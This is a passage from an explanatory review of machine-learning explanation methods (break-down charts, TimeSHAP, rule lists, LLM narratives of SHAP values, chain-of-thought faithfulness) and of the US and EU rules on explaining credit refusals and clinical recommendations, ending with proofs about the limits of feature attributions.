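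Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2019) published a longer version of the study under the same title. It added a slower search for the best possible order, and the best of the quick methods came close to the search's results. Mokoena, Celik and Marivate (2022) report in *Why is this an anomaly?* that newer sequential explanations outperform the 2015 ones. They also prefer a different measure of effort, the area under the curve that tracks the analyst's certainty as she sees more features. The minimum feature prefix records only when the curve first crosses the threshold, so it does not measure how quickly her certainty changed before that or whether it lasted.

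The 2015 experiments measured effort only on true anomalies. The method would also show a harmless payment's most suspicious features first, and Siddiqui and colleagues accept that this may not help an analyst clear it faster. It could even persuade the analyst to block the payment. A low minimum feature prefix is therefore not enough to recommend the method to a fraud team that spends most of its time on false alarms.

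### Break-down charts

A break-down chart also adds features one at a time, but it gives each feature a number. Staniak and Biecek (2018), in *Explanations of model predictions with live and breakDown packages*, start from the model's average prediction for a set of past records. In every record, they then set one feature after another to the applicant's value, and they draw each change in the average as a bar. The bars form a waterfall chart that leads from the average prediction to the applicant's own.

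In the toy credit model, the applicant's risk is 55% and the reference applicant's is 10%. The bars between them depend on the order:

| Order | First bar | Second bar | Third bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card use, missed payment, short history | Card use: 10 | Missed payment: 30 | Short history: 5 |
| Missed payment, card use, short history | Missed payment: 15 | Card use: 25 | Short history: 5 |

Both charts add up to 45 points and describe the model correctly. But the missed payment is the largest factor in one and card use is the largest in the other, because whichever factor comes later also gets the extra 15 points for the combination.

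Staniak and Biecek let the software choose the order of the features. It can start at the baseline and repeatedly add the feature that moves the prediction furthest, or start at the full prediction and repeatedly drop the feature that matters least. In the toy model, both searches put the missed payment first, with 15 points, and card use second, with 25. A loan officer looking for the main reason would name the missed payment if they went by the first bar, but card use if they went by the longest.

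The order in which the software adds features can even turn a reason for the prediction into a reason against it. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (Gosiewska and Biecek, 2019) explains a model that gives a two-year-old boy in second class a 96% chance of surviving the sinking of the Titanic. If the software adds his sex, then his class, then his age, second class lowers his chance by 7 percentage points. If it adds age before class, second class raises his chance by 48 points. Most second-class passengers were adults, so his class lowers his chance if the software hasn't yet added his age. Once it has, it compares him with other children, most of whom travelled in third class.

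The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* lists three ways to deal with the problem. One is to put the most important features first, as Staniak and Biecek do, though this order is still arbitrary. Another is to average over all orders, which gives the Shapley values of 17.5 points for card use and 22.5 for the missed payment.

The third way is to draw a single bar for features that act together. Gosiewska and Biecek calculate how much a pair of features changes the prediction and subtract the change each makes alone. For card use and the missed payment, this leaves the extra 15 points. Their software ranks this result alongside the single features and, if it ranks higher, draws one bar for the pair. In the toy model, the pair ties with the missed payment alone, so a tie-break would decide whether the loan officer sees one bar of 40 points or two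 bars.

On a public credit data set, this method found at least one such pair in 14 of 50 explanations of a random forest. It also found pairs in all 50 explanations of a bank-marketing model whose trees were too shallow to combine features. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute such findings to correlations in the data. The scale may also be responsible, because effects that add up in log odds no longer add up when converted to probabilities.

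Users can also set the order of the factors themselves. The tutorial *Step 8. Shapley values and the Break-down plots*, which explains a health model's prediction for a 76-year-old man with hypertension, mentions a software option for this. A lender could use that option to move a factor up or down the list of reasons without changing the model, so a monitor who reviews break-down charts needs to know who chose the order.

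### Timelines of events

The events in a bank account's history already have an order. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) studies a model at the company Feedzai for detecting account takeover, a fraud in which a criminal gains access to a customer's account and moves money. The model is a recurrent neural network, which reads events in sequence and carries a numerical summary of earlier events forward to each new one. Ordinary SHAP software changes only the values of the latest event, so it cannot attribute any of the prediction to earlier ones.

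TimeSHAP arranges the history in a grid, with a column for each event and a row for each feature. It switches off an event by replacing its column with average values from the training data, and switches off a feature by doing the same to its row. It then uses Kernel SHAP to estimate Shapley values, treating either the events or the features as the players.

The median history behind an alert had about 139 events, which allows far too many combinations to try. TimeSHAP therefore groups old events that hardly affect the score. It splits the history into an older and a recent block and calculates the Shapley value of the older one, which takes only four predictions. Suppose the score is 0.02 with both blocks switched off, 0.03 with only the older block, 0.80 with only the recent block and 0.82 with both. The older block adds 0.01 if it comes first and 0.02 if it comes second, so its value is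 the average, 0.015. The software moves the dividing line back one event at a time until this value falls below a tolerance, which Bento and colleagues set at 0.025. It then treats the older block as a single event. This reduced the median history to 14 events.

Each cell of the grid is one feature of one event, such as the amount of the latest payment. TimeSHAP searches for important cells where important events and features cross, and groups the rest. In an example with 60 events and 10 features, this leaves 13 groups instead of 600 cells.

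One of the alerts concerned an account with 286 events and had a score of 0.84. The attributions for the last five events were:

| Event | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Change to the account's settings | 0.48 |
| Login | 0.05 |
| Transaction | 0.09 |
| Transaction | 0.24 |
| Transaction that triggered the explanation | 0.00 |

A criminal who has taken over an account often changes its settings, logs in and then moves money. The explanation highlights the change of settings, which an analyst could easily overlook if she examined only the latest transaction. In another case, the latest transaction mattered most. Its unusually high amount, one of more than 2,000 cells, contributed 0.21 to a score of 0.57.

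On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score. The customer's age was also among the most influential features, and a later audit found that the model wrongly flagged older customers more often. A monitor could have found this by comparing error rates across age groups, but the attributions gave a reason to look at age.

Fraud experts recognised the patterns, which shows that the explanations were plausible but is only weak evidence that they were faithful to the model. The explanations were also unstable. When Bento and colleagues repeated the calculation ten times, the standard deviation of the event attributions was 1.71 times their mean without grouping and still 0.98 times with it. In addition, an event made of average values is part login and part transaction, and no real account contains such an event.

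Intensive-care records have a similar form, with a column for each hour and a row for each measurement. Bento and colleagues describe earlier work in which Ho and colleagues explained a recurrent network's predictions of death in intensive care. Ho and colleagues held the network's summary of the past fixed and changed only the current measurements. Suppose a patient's blood pressure collapsed at 2 a.m. and recovered by 8 a.m., but the network still predicts a high risk because of the collapse. This method can only divide the risk among the 8 a.m. readings, whereas with an event attribution the doctor could see that the risk came from 2 a.m. A slow decline would be harder to show even with event attribution, because each hour's readings resemble those of the hour before, so each hour would get only a small share of the credit.

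A timeline shows events in the order the network read them, but the attributions show only how much the final score depends on each event. To find out what the network would have predicted at an earlier point, a monitor would have to run the model again on the history up to that point.

### Decision paths and rule lists

With a decision tree, the steps of the explanation are the model's own calculation. Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability in Context*, give an example of a small tree for loans. It can also take the form of a rule list, which a computer checks from the top until a rule applies:

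1. If the credit score is below 600, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if income is above $40,000, approve.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant has been employed for at least two years, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

An applicant has a credit score of 580, an income of $28,000 and six years of employment. The first rule applies, so the computer refuses her without using her income. The full explanation of her refusal is therefore one step long, and no further test is needed to show that it is faithful. Each "otherwise" matters because the third rule, read on its own, would seem to mean that she should be approved.

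Even a faithful path can leave out what an applicant needs to know. The first applicant would get the loan if she raised her score to 600, because she has worked long enough. Someone with the same score and income but only one year of employment would get the same explanation. If he raised his score to 600, he would be refused again under rule 4. To warn him, the lender would have to run the remaining rules.

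The order of the rules is also partly a design choice. A tree could check income first, then employment where necessary, and the credit score last, and still make the same decision for everyone. The first applicant's path would then include her low income.

Paths through a decision tree stay short even when the tree is fairly large. In a balanced tree with 512 endpoints, each applicant's path has only nine yes-or-no questions, so an end-user can follow her own path, though a monitor would have to read all 512. A boosted-tree model doesn't give an applicant a single path to follow, because she takes a separate path through each of its hundreds of trees.

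### Retelling another model's attributions

A language model can turn a list of attributions into sentences. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) introduced software that uses GPT-4 to write explanations from SHAP values and counterfactuals. The paper uses a refused loan as an example and argues that a SHAP chart leaves the applicant to work out the explanation herself.

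*Explingo* (2024) gives a language model a short instruction, a description of what the model being explained predicts, and a list of features with their values and SHAP contributions. In one example, the model being explained predicts house prices, and the list includes a living area of 2,090 square feet with a contribution of about 16,382. The language model then writes a paragraph from this material. It does not run the model being explained, so anything it adds about how the prediction came about is a guess.

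For the toy applicant, the input would be 22.5 points for the missed payment, 17.5 for high card use and 5 for the short history. The language model might write that the missed payment mattered most "because it suggests that you are struggling to pay your bills". The ranking comes from the SHAP values, but the language model added the reason. *How good is my story?* (2024) separates these two kinds of statement. A second language model extracts the claims from the text, and software compares those about features with the SHAP table. The table cannot be used to check the added assumptions. Even text that matches the table perfectly can be no more faithful to the original model than the SHAP values are.

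Follow-up questions make a language model more likely to guess. Bello and colleagues give GPT-4 the SHAP values for a refused applicant, including −0.25 for her income of $28,000. When she asks what would happen if she earned more, GPT-4 replies that an income of about $50,000 might bring the contribution close to zero or above. The SHAP values cannot support this estimate because they describe only her present record. Answering her question required a simulation, which GPT-4 offers to run only after giving the estimate.

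The same happens with the small loan tree. GPT-4 correctly tells the applicant with six years of employment that her credit score is too low, but says a score above 600 would make her eligible for full evaluation. A program that reran the tree with the higher score would have shown that she would be approved.

### Reasons written before or after an answer

A bank can also ask a language model to assess an application and give its reasons. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025) reviews 60 papers on language models in credit and finance, and places chain-of-thought prompting in a separate category from post-hoc methods such as SHAP and LIME. One study in the review used chain-of-thought prompts to classify the sentiment of financial news, while another used ChatGPT to put SHAP and LIME results into words. Both systems could give a user a similar paragraph, but only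 the first system's text comes from the model that made the prediction.

Before each new word or word fragment, a language model calculates a probability for every possible continuation, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. The position of the reasons therefore matters. If *x* is the loan application, *r* the written reasons and *a* the answer, a chain of thought comes from

$$r\sim p(r\mid x),\qquad a\sim p(a\mid x,r)$$

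and a rationale written afterwards comes from

$$a\sim p(a\mid x),\qquad r\sim p(r\mid x,a)$$

Here *p* stands for the model's probabilities, and the symbol ~ means that the software draws the text from them. In a chain of thought, the reasons are part of the input from which the model calculates its answer. A rationale is generated after the answer, so it cannot have influenced the answer. It may still be correct about the real causes, but the procedure only makes it likely to be text that would follow such an answer.

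Suppose the prompt contains a lender's rule against debts above 35% of income, and the applicant owes $10,000 and earns $28,000. With a chain of thought, the model might first write that her debts are about 36% of her income and then refuse her the loan. The 36% can be an intermediate result that the model writes down and uses later, in which case the written step is also a step of the computation.

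But the chain may not be the reason for the answer. The answer depends on *x* as well as on *r*, so the model might have refused her whatever percentage it had written, perhaps because of her postcode. A language model can reach its answer without using the sentences before it, whereas a computer following a decision tree must pass rule 1 to reach rule 2. Researchers can test this by changing the chain and checking whether the answer changes too. The chain also leaves out the calculation, through many layers of the network, that produces each word.

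Many recent models write long chains of thought without a special prompt because developers have trained them to do so, often by rewarding correct final answers. Such rewards do not directly encourage steps that a person can follow. Some products also show the user only a summary of the chain.

A loan officer can still get some use from the text without knowing whether it is faithful. She can divide 10,000 by 28,000, look up the lender's limit and check whether the stated argument supports the refusal. If it does, the lender has a defensible reason for refusing the loan, though possibly not the one that produced the model's answer.

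## What the law and supervisors require

A language model's stated reason for refusing a loan may be defensible without being the actual basis for the refusal. A US lender could not put such a reason in its refusal letter, because the law allows only reasons that counted in the decision. European law focuses on how the lender used the applicant's data and on the applicant's right to a review. Separate rules cover bank validators and clinicians, and several of them are not binding or not yet in force.

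### Refused applicants in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that now include race, sex and age. Regulation B implements the Act. Its section on refusals, reproduced in the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, applies to almost every lender. A lender that refuses an application must notify the applicant in writing within 30 days of receiving the complete application. The notice must include either the specific reasons or a statement that the applicant can have them if she asks within 60 days. Larger businesses that apply for credit get reasons only if they ask in writing, and a lender that receives no more than 150 applications a year can give reasons orally.

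The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender cannot just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or qualifying score. According to the CFPB commentary, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender cannot leave out a principal reason, even one with no obvious connection to creditworthiness, such as the age of a car. In the earlier postcode example, the letter citing the applicant's debts would breach Regulation B, because debt played no part in the decision.

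US law requires a lender's stated reasons to be faithful to its actual decision, but the statement can be very short. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An applicant who reads "length of credit history" can check whether the lender has the right dates, but she does not learn how long she would have to wait before applying again.

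The reasons a lender gives must also come from the stage of its process that led to the refusal. If a scoring model rejects the application before anyone reads it, the reasons must come from the model. If the application passes the model and a loan officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the model scored the same factors. If the model's result is borderline and an officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the model and the officer's review.

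The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires the lender to disclose any credit score it used and up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of credit inquiries. Disclosing these factors does not satisfy Regulation B, because they explain the score rather than the lender's decision. A lender that copies the reason codes from a purchased score into its letter may therefore meet the Act's requirement but not Regulation B's.

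The CFPB once told lenders, in Circular 2022-03, that a model's complexity did not excuse them from explaining its decisions. In a footnote, it warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), lenders could not tick a reason on the checklist in the agency's sample form unless it accurately and specifically identified the real one. If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, for instance, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be acceptable.

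The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents. Its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gives only general grounds, chiefly that guidance should reduce the burden on companies. It describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and raises no specific objection to either circular. Lenders must still give accurate reasons, because that duty comes from Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted. But lenders no longer have an official warning about post-hoc approximations. The agency also announced in the notice that it would cut its enforcement to what statutes require, though applicants can still sue.

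In April 2026 the CFPB amended the regulation. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removes liability for disparate impact, which arises when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without a legitimate justification. A neutral criterion now breaches the regulation only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy to intentionally favour or disadvantage such a group. The amendments did not change section 1002.9, and the new commentary states that lenders running special credit programmes must still notify the people they reject.

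Accurate reasons may matter more as a result. Suppose a monitor finds that most of the people the postcode model refuses are of one ethnicity. Before the change, that pattern could support a claim under Regulation B without proof of intent. A claimant now has to show what the lender intended, and an applicant whose letter names the postcode would at least know where to look for evidence.

The amendments took effect on 21 July 2026, and according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a pending lawsuit in Washington seeks to vacate them. The August edition of Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes the court's schedule as lengthy. It also reports that Illinois has enacted its own disparate-impact standard for credit decisions.

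### Refused applicants in the European Union

In the EU, the duty to explain a decision depends on whether it was fully automated. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. A company may make such decisions if a contract requires them or the person consents, but she can then demand human intervention, give her view and contest the outcome. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". These duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use her data.

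Often one company calculates a score and another refuses the customer. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, that the bureau itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that a lender relies on heavily (C-634/21). Without that ruling, the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the bank would not know how the bureau had calculated the score and the bureau could say that it had not made the decision to refuse.

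In February 2025, the CJEU explained what a credit bureau must tell a the person it has assessed, in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that the refusal puzzled her because her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic of the check, or even an adequate reason for withholding it. The court responsible for enforcing that decision asked the CJEU what Dun & Bradstreet had to do in practice.

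The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, according to a passage of the judgment quoted by datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) adds that she must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. The company does not have to hand over its algorithm, and a complicated formula would not count as an explanation. If the company believes the information contains a trade secret, it must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against her right. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

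The words "actually applied" appear to rule out an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. Yet the Court also suggested that a national court might accept a statement of how far different data would have led to a different result. Such a counterfactual explanation can be correct while revealing almost nothing about the procedure. The refused applicant in the toy credit model would learn that the lender would have approved her without the missed payment, but not that her card use had made the missed payment count twice as much. She would learn something about both from a list of SHAP values, but the list would not describe the procedure either. National courts will have to decide how much detail is enough.

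From 20 November 2026, lenders will also have duties under Article 18 of the new Consumer Credit Directive. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages, and binds lenders through national laws. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness, the applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks and how it affected the decision. She can also give her own view and have a person review both the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses her, it must tell her that it used automated processing and how to contest the result.

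The word "involves" makes this right easier to use than Article 22. Under Article 22, a bank might argue that a refusal was not solely automated because a loan officer read the score and then signed the refusal. That argument would not help the bank under Article 18, because the score was still part of the assessment.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a more general right. If a decision significantly harms someone, they can obtain from the organisation using the AI system "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers systems on a list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for listed systems to 2 December 2027. The postponed chapter does not include Article 86, but it does include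 the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, on which Article 86 depends. Applicants therefore probably cannot make much use of the right before that date.

People whose payments a fraud model blocks have weaker rights. The AI Act expressly excludes fraud detection from its entry on credit scoring. In the US, Regulation B generally does not treat a card payment declined at a shop as a refusal of credit. A European customer might still rely on the GDPR if the block was fully automated and seriously affected her. None of these laws requires a bank to give its fraud analysts an explanation, so a bank that gives them one does so because it expects the explanation to help.

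### Teams that check a bank's models

US bank supervisors replaced their main guidance on models on 17 April 2026. The new text, known as SR 26-2, comes from the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It is attached to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

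The guidance mentions explanations where it describes how validators assess whether a model's design is sound. They may examine the theory behind the model, but for some models "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. A validator could therefore test a boosted-tree credit model by comparing it with a simpler one, without calculating SHAP values. The guidance also describes checking performance by comparing predictions with what later happened and monitoring for changes in customers or markets, but it does not mention explanations there.

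The document is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor model management breaks a law or makes the bank unsafe. The guidance it replaced came with a more explicit handbook, a 2021 OCC booklet. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that this booklet had examiners assess whether a bank considered explainability when rating a model's risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinds the booklet, along with a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models.

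The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because the agencies consider them too new and too changeable. If a bank scores applicants with boosted trees and has a language model turn the SHAP values into a refusal letter, the guidance covers the trees but not the language model, and Regulation B still covers the letter. The OCC says the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, and that until then each bank should use its own risk management to decide which controls such tools need.

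Regulation B has one stricter monitoring requirement, which is also a check on performance. A lender that uses age as a predictive factor in a scoring system must regularly revalidate the system on its own data, for example by comparing the share of late payers in each score band. According to the National Law Review's *CFPB Updates ECOA Baseline Review Procedures*, CFPB examiners still review lenders' models, although their procedures of July 2026 no longer refer to disparate impact. State supervisors are adding their own instructions. In September 2026, Ballard Spahr noted a new AI framework for state bank examiners and draft rules on automated decisions in Colorado.

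It is harder to say whether a bank should be allowed to use a model that its own staff cannot explain. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that most guidelines on models never mention explainability but implicitly require it. Directors must understand a model well enough to challenge it, and validators must judge whether its design makes sense. A bank that uses a deep neural network can hardly meet these requirements if supervisors read them strictly. Most guidelines also impose more scrutiny on riskier models, and an opaque model in an important role will probably receive a high risk rating, so banks will face the greatest demand for explanations of the models they are least able to explain.

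The paper proposes that supervisors accept less explainability in return for better performance if the bank adds safeguards. It cites the international body of insurance supervisors, which recommends measures such as better data management, human oversight and systems designed to fail safely or pass unfamiliar cases to a person. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could restrict complex AI to certain kinds of risk or set a minimum capital requirement that applies even if the model's result is lower.

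Accepting an opaque model that validators only partly understand is reasonable only if it performs better than the best interpretable alternative, and the bank should have to show that it does. In the credit example by Nair and colleagues, constraining a network so that its reasons made sense slightly improved its results. Even if a supervisor accepts the opaque model, the lender still has duties to its customers. Regulation B makes no exception for accurate models when the lender writes to a refused applicant.

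Other countries expect more of the people who monitor models than the US does. Canada's November 2023 draft of Guideline E-23 required validators to make sure that the people concerned could understand a model. The Canadian supervisor published the final guideline in September 2025, and it will apply to federally regulated banks and insurers from 1 May 2027. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates goes further on purchased models, which a bank must not consider fit for purpose unless it fully understands them. By that standard, many of the UK firms that told the Bank of England they only partly understood their AI would have to stop using some of it.

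### Clinicians who receive a recommendation

US law gives clinicians no general right to an explanation, but it rewards software companies for providing one. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
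- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient.
- It supports a health professional's decisions on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables that professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA interprets "basis" in the last condition to mean more than feature attributions. Its guidance, revised in January 2026, recommends that developers describe in plain language the method, the data behind it and the validation results, and point out anything important missing from the patient's record. This information would come close to answering the emergency physician's question about the TREWS validation study. The revision also relaxed the FDA's approach. For example, the agency no longer intends to enforce its device rules against software that offers a single recommendation where only one is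 clinically appropriate, if the software otherwise qualifies.

A developer cannot always avoid regulation by adding explanations. Software that reads X-rays fails the first condition, however good its heat maps are. Urgent alarms can also fall short, because a clinician who must act within minutes has no time for an independent review. TREWS went through FDA clearance even though it used stars to help explain its alerts.

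Another US rule covers predictive tools inside electronic health records. Since January 2025, a developer that wants federal certification for its record system has had to let users see 31 standard items of information about each predictive tool it supplies. These include the tool's purpose, its input features, how the developer tested it for validity and fairness, and how often it will be updated. They describe the whole model, not a particular alert. A hospital could learn from them that a sepsis model uses antibiotic orders as an input, which would have been useful to know about the first version of Epic's sepsis model. The rule does not cover models that a hospital builds for itself. In December 2025, the health department proposed abolishing these disclosures as part of a wider cut in certification requirements.

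The EU's AI Act places the duty more directly on the developer. Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, where applicable, any functions that help explain the output. Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. The design must also enable them to stay aware of "automation bias", the Act's term for a tendency to rely too much on the output. Neither article requires a particular kind of explanation.

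Most AI in medical devices that need outside certification counts as high-risk, but the postponed duties for it begin only on 2 August 2028. They also do little for patients, because Article 86 covers systems on the list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency triage, but not medical devices as such. A patient whose doctor follows a diagnostic model would usually have to ask the doctor for an explanation.

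### Reasons, logic and the means to contest

| Rule | What it provides | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B, section 1002.9 | The lender's principal reasons for refusing an applicant | In force |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The logic of an automated decision, and a way to contest it | In force |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | An explanation of a credit assessment and a human review | Applies from 20 November 2026 |
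| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of a decision | Probably little effect before December 2027 |
| US model guidance, SR 26-2 | Interpretability as one option for validators | Current, not enforceable |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Expectations for managing models, including AI | Applies from 1 May 2027 |
| Cures Act test | An exemption for software whose basis a clinician can review | In force, with new FDA guidance |
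| US certification of health records | Facts about a predictive tool | In effect from January 2025, abolition proposed that December |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Output that users can interpret and override | Medical devices from August 2028 |

Suppose the missed payment in the toy applicant's record is a bank's mistake. A US letter that lists it among the reasons lets her spot the error at once and dispute it with the credit bureau, but Regulation B gives her no right to make the lender reconsider. In the EU, an account of the logic would tell her that the lender uses payment records and perhaps that a clean record would have changed the result. Under Article 18 of the directive, she could then show evidence of the mistake to a person at the lender and have the decision reviewed.

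A list of reasons helps the applicant less if her record is correct and her complaint is about the model. She might think it unfair that a missed payment counts for more when someone also has high card use, but she would need an explanation of the model's logic, not a letter with two short reasons, to discover this and object to it. A human review could change the outcome only if the reviewer is willing to depart from the score, and no rule guarantees that. A reviewer who sees a plausible explanation that misrepresents how the model reached its score may confirm the mistake.

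The lender chooses how to produce the explanation. The commentary to Regulation B comes closest to setting a technical standard. It gives two comparison groups, and a lender may use either, even where they produce different reasons. EU law has no equivalent, so a lender there can choose any baseline for its SHAP values, but it still has to satisfy a court that it explained the procedure "actually applied".

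## What can be proved about feature attributions

A lender that offers SHAP values to a court as an account of the procedure "actually applied" must first say which kind it calculated. Two definitions are in common use, and they can produce different reasons for the same applicant when features are correlated. Researchers have also proved limits on what anyone can conclude from attributions. These limits apply even to exact values, so better software cannot remove them.

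### Two ways to credit correlated features

Suppose a lender's model uses only income. The lender also records postcodes, and all applicants from the same postcode have the same income. The average predicted risk is 20%, and one applicant's is 30%. SHAP has to divide the extra 10 points between income and postcode, and the split depends on how it fills in a feature that it treats as unknown.

The interventional definition fills in unknown features from all past records. The conditional definition uses only records that match the applicant on the known features:

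$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Here *f* is the model, $x_S$ contains the applicant's values for the known features *S*, *X* is a random past record, and $\bar S$ is the set of unknown features.

| Known features | Average risk, interventional | Average risk, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
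| Income | 30% | 30% |
| Postcode | 20% | 30% |
| Both | 30% | 30% |

Under the interventional definition, income gets all 10 points and the postcode gets none. Under the conditional definition, whichever feature the software adds first gets all 10, so each averages 5.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call interventional values true to the model and conditional values true to the data, and argue that the choice between them should depend on the purpose. They prefer interventional values for explaining refused loans. In a linear model, the interventional value of feature *i* is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, the feature's coefficient multiplied by the gap between the applicant's value and the feature's average.

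They tested both versions with a logistic regression trained on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by each kind of value, then replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their averages. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost inevitable, because replacing a feature with its average lowers the log odds by exactly that feature's interventional value. The test confirms what interventional values measure, but it doesn't show that real applicants could use them to get a loan.

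Interventional values also suit US refusal letters better, because the lender must name factors it actually considered. With conditional values, the lender could end up naming the postcode even though the model never used it.

The choice is harder for a monitor checking for discrimination. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict five-year mortality from the records of 25,535 people and left out body mass index. The interventional definition gave the index no credit, but the conditional one gave it some because it was correlated with features the model used. The researchers suggest that conditional values could similarly reveal a model's hidden dependence on a sensitive feature.

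If the omitted feature is ethnicity, an interventional value of zero shows only that ethnicity is not an input, which the monitor could have learned from the list of inputs. A nonzero conditional value shows that the inputs carry information about ethnicity, but not whether the lender chose them as a proxy or how many more people the model refuses in one group than in another. She would learn the difference in refusals more directly by comparing refusal rates.

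Interventional values also have a weakness, because the software has to run the model on records that could not exist, such as a low income in a postcode where everyone is rich. Suppose the lender replaces its model with one that uses only the postcode. Every real applicant gets the same prediction as before, but the interventional values now give the postcode all 10 points, while the conditional values stay at 5 each. A monitor who sees only the lender's decisions therefore cannot tell the two models apart, and a lender could change its stated reasons without changing any decisions.

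The dispute has continued since 2020. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost every use. It reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values in risk management because interventional values rely on impossible records. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) rejects the slogan, arguing that conditional values are true to both the model and the data. It still recommends interventional values in court and conditional values in a hospital.

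The hospital case makes sense if the doctor wants to learn about the disease and not the software. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, then explained a model that had picked only a few genes from each correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40. But *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that conditional values have the disadvantage of requiring an estimate of how all the features depend on one another. A poor estimate would add errors unrelated to the model.

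### When attributions do no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proved that SHAP values alone do not justify the conclusion that earning more would reduce an applicant's risk. An applicant will probably draw this conclusion if she reads that her income added 10 points to her risk.

In this example, two models use only income. Half of the baseline population earns $20,000 and half earns $80,000. Each model's predicted risk changes in a straight line between the incomes shown.

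| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 36% | 36% |
| $35,000 | 32% | 28% |
| $40,000 (the applicant) | 30% | 30% |
| $45,000 | 28% | 32% |
| $80,000 | 4% | 4% |

Both models have a baseline risk of 20%, so both give her income a SHAP value of plus 10 points. A $5,000 raise would lower her risk under model A and increase it under model B.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A complete method produces values that add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. If a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a linear method gives each feature the value it would have had on its own. SHAP meets both conditions. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from the baseline to the case. The theorem does not cover LIME or simple saliency maps.

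The theorem also requires a class of models flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the applicant's value with a wide range of straight-line behaviour further away, where some of the baseline population must lie. Neural networks of moderate size meet this requirement, but linear models do not. A lender can also rule out model B by requiring that risk never rises with income, a constraint similar to those Nair and colleagues used. The applicant would then know the direction from the constraint, not from SHAP. The theorem as stated does not cover boosted trees, because they predict in steps, but one could build a similar pair of models out of steps.

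"No better than guessing" refers to a test in which someone sees the attributions and must decide between two possibilities, such as whether the risk rises or falls with income. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among models of one kind, and sensitivity is the lowest among models of the other. For any way of reading the attributions,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

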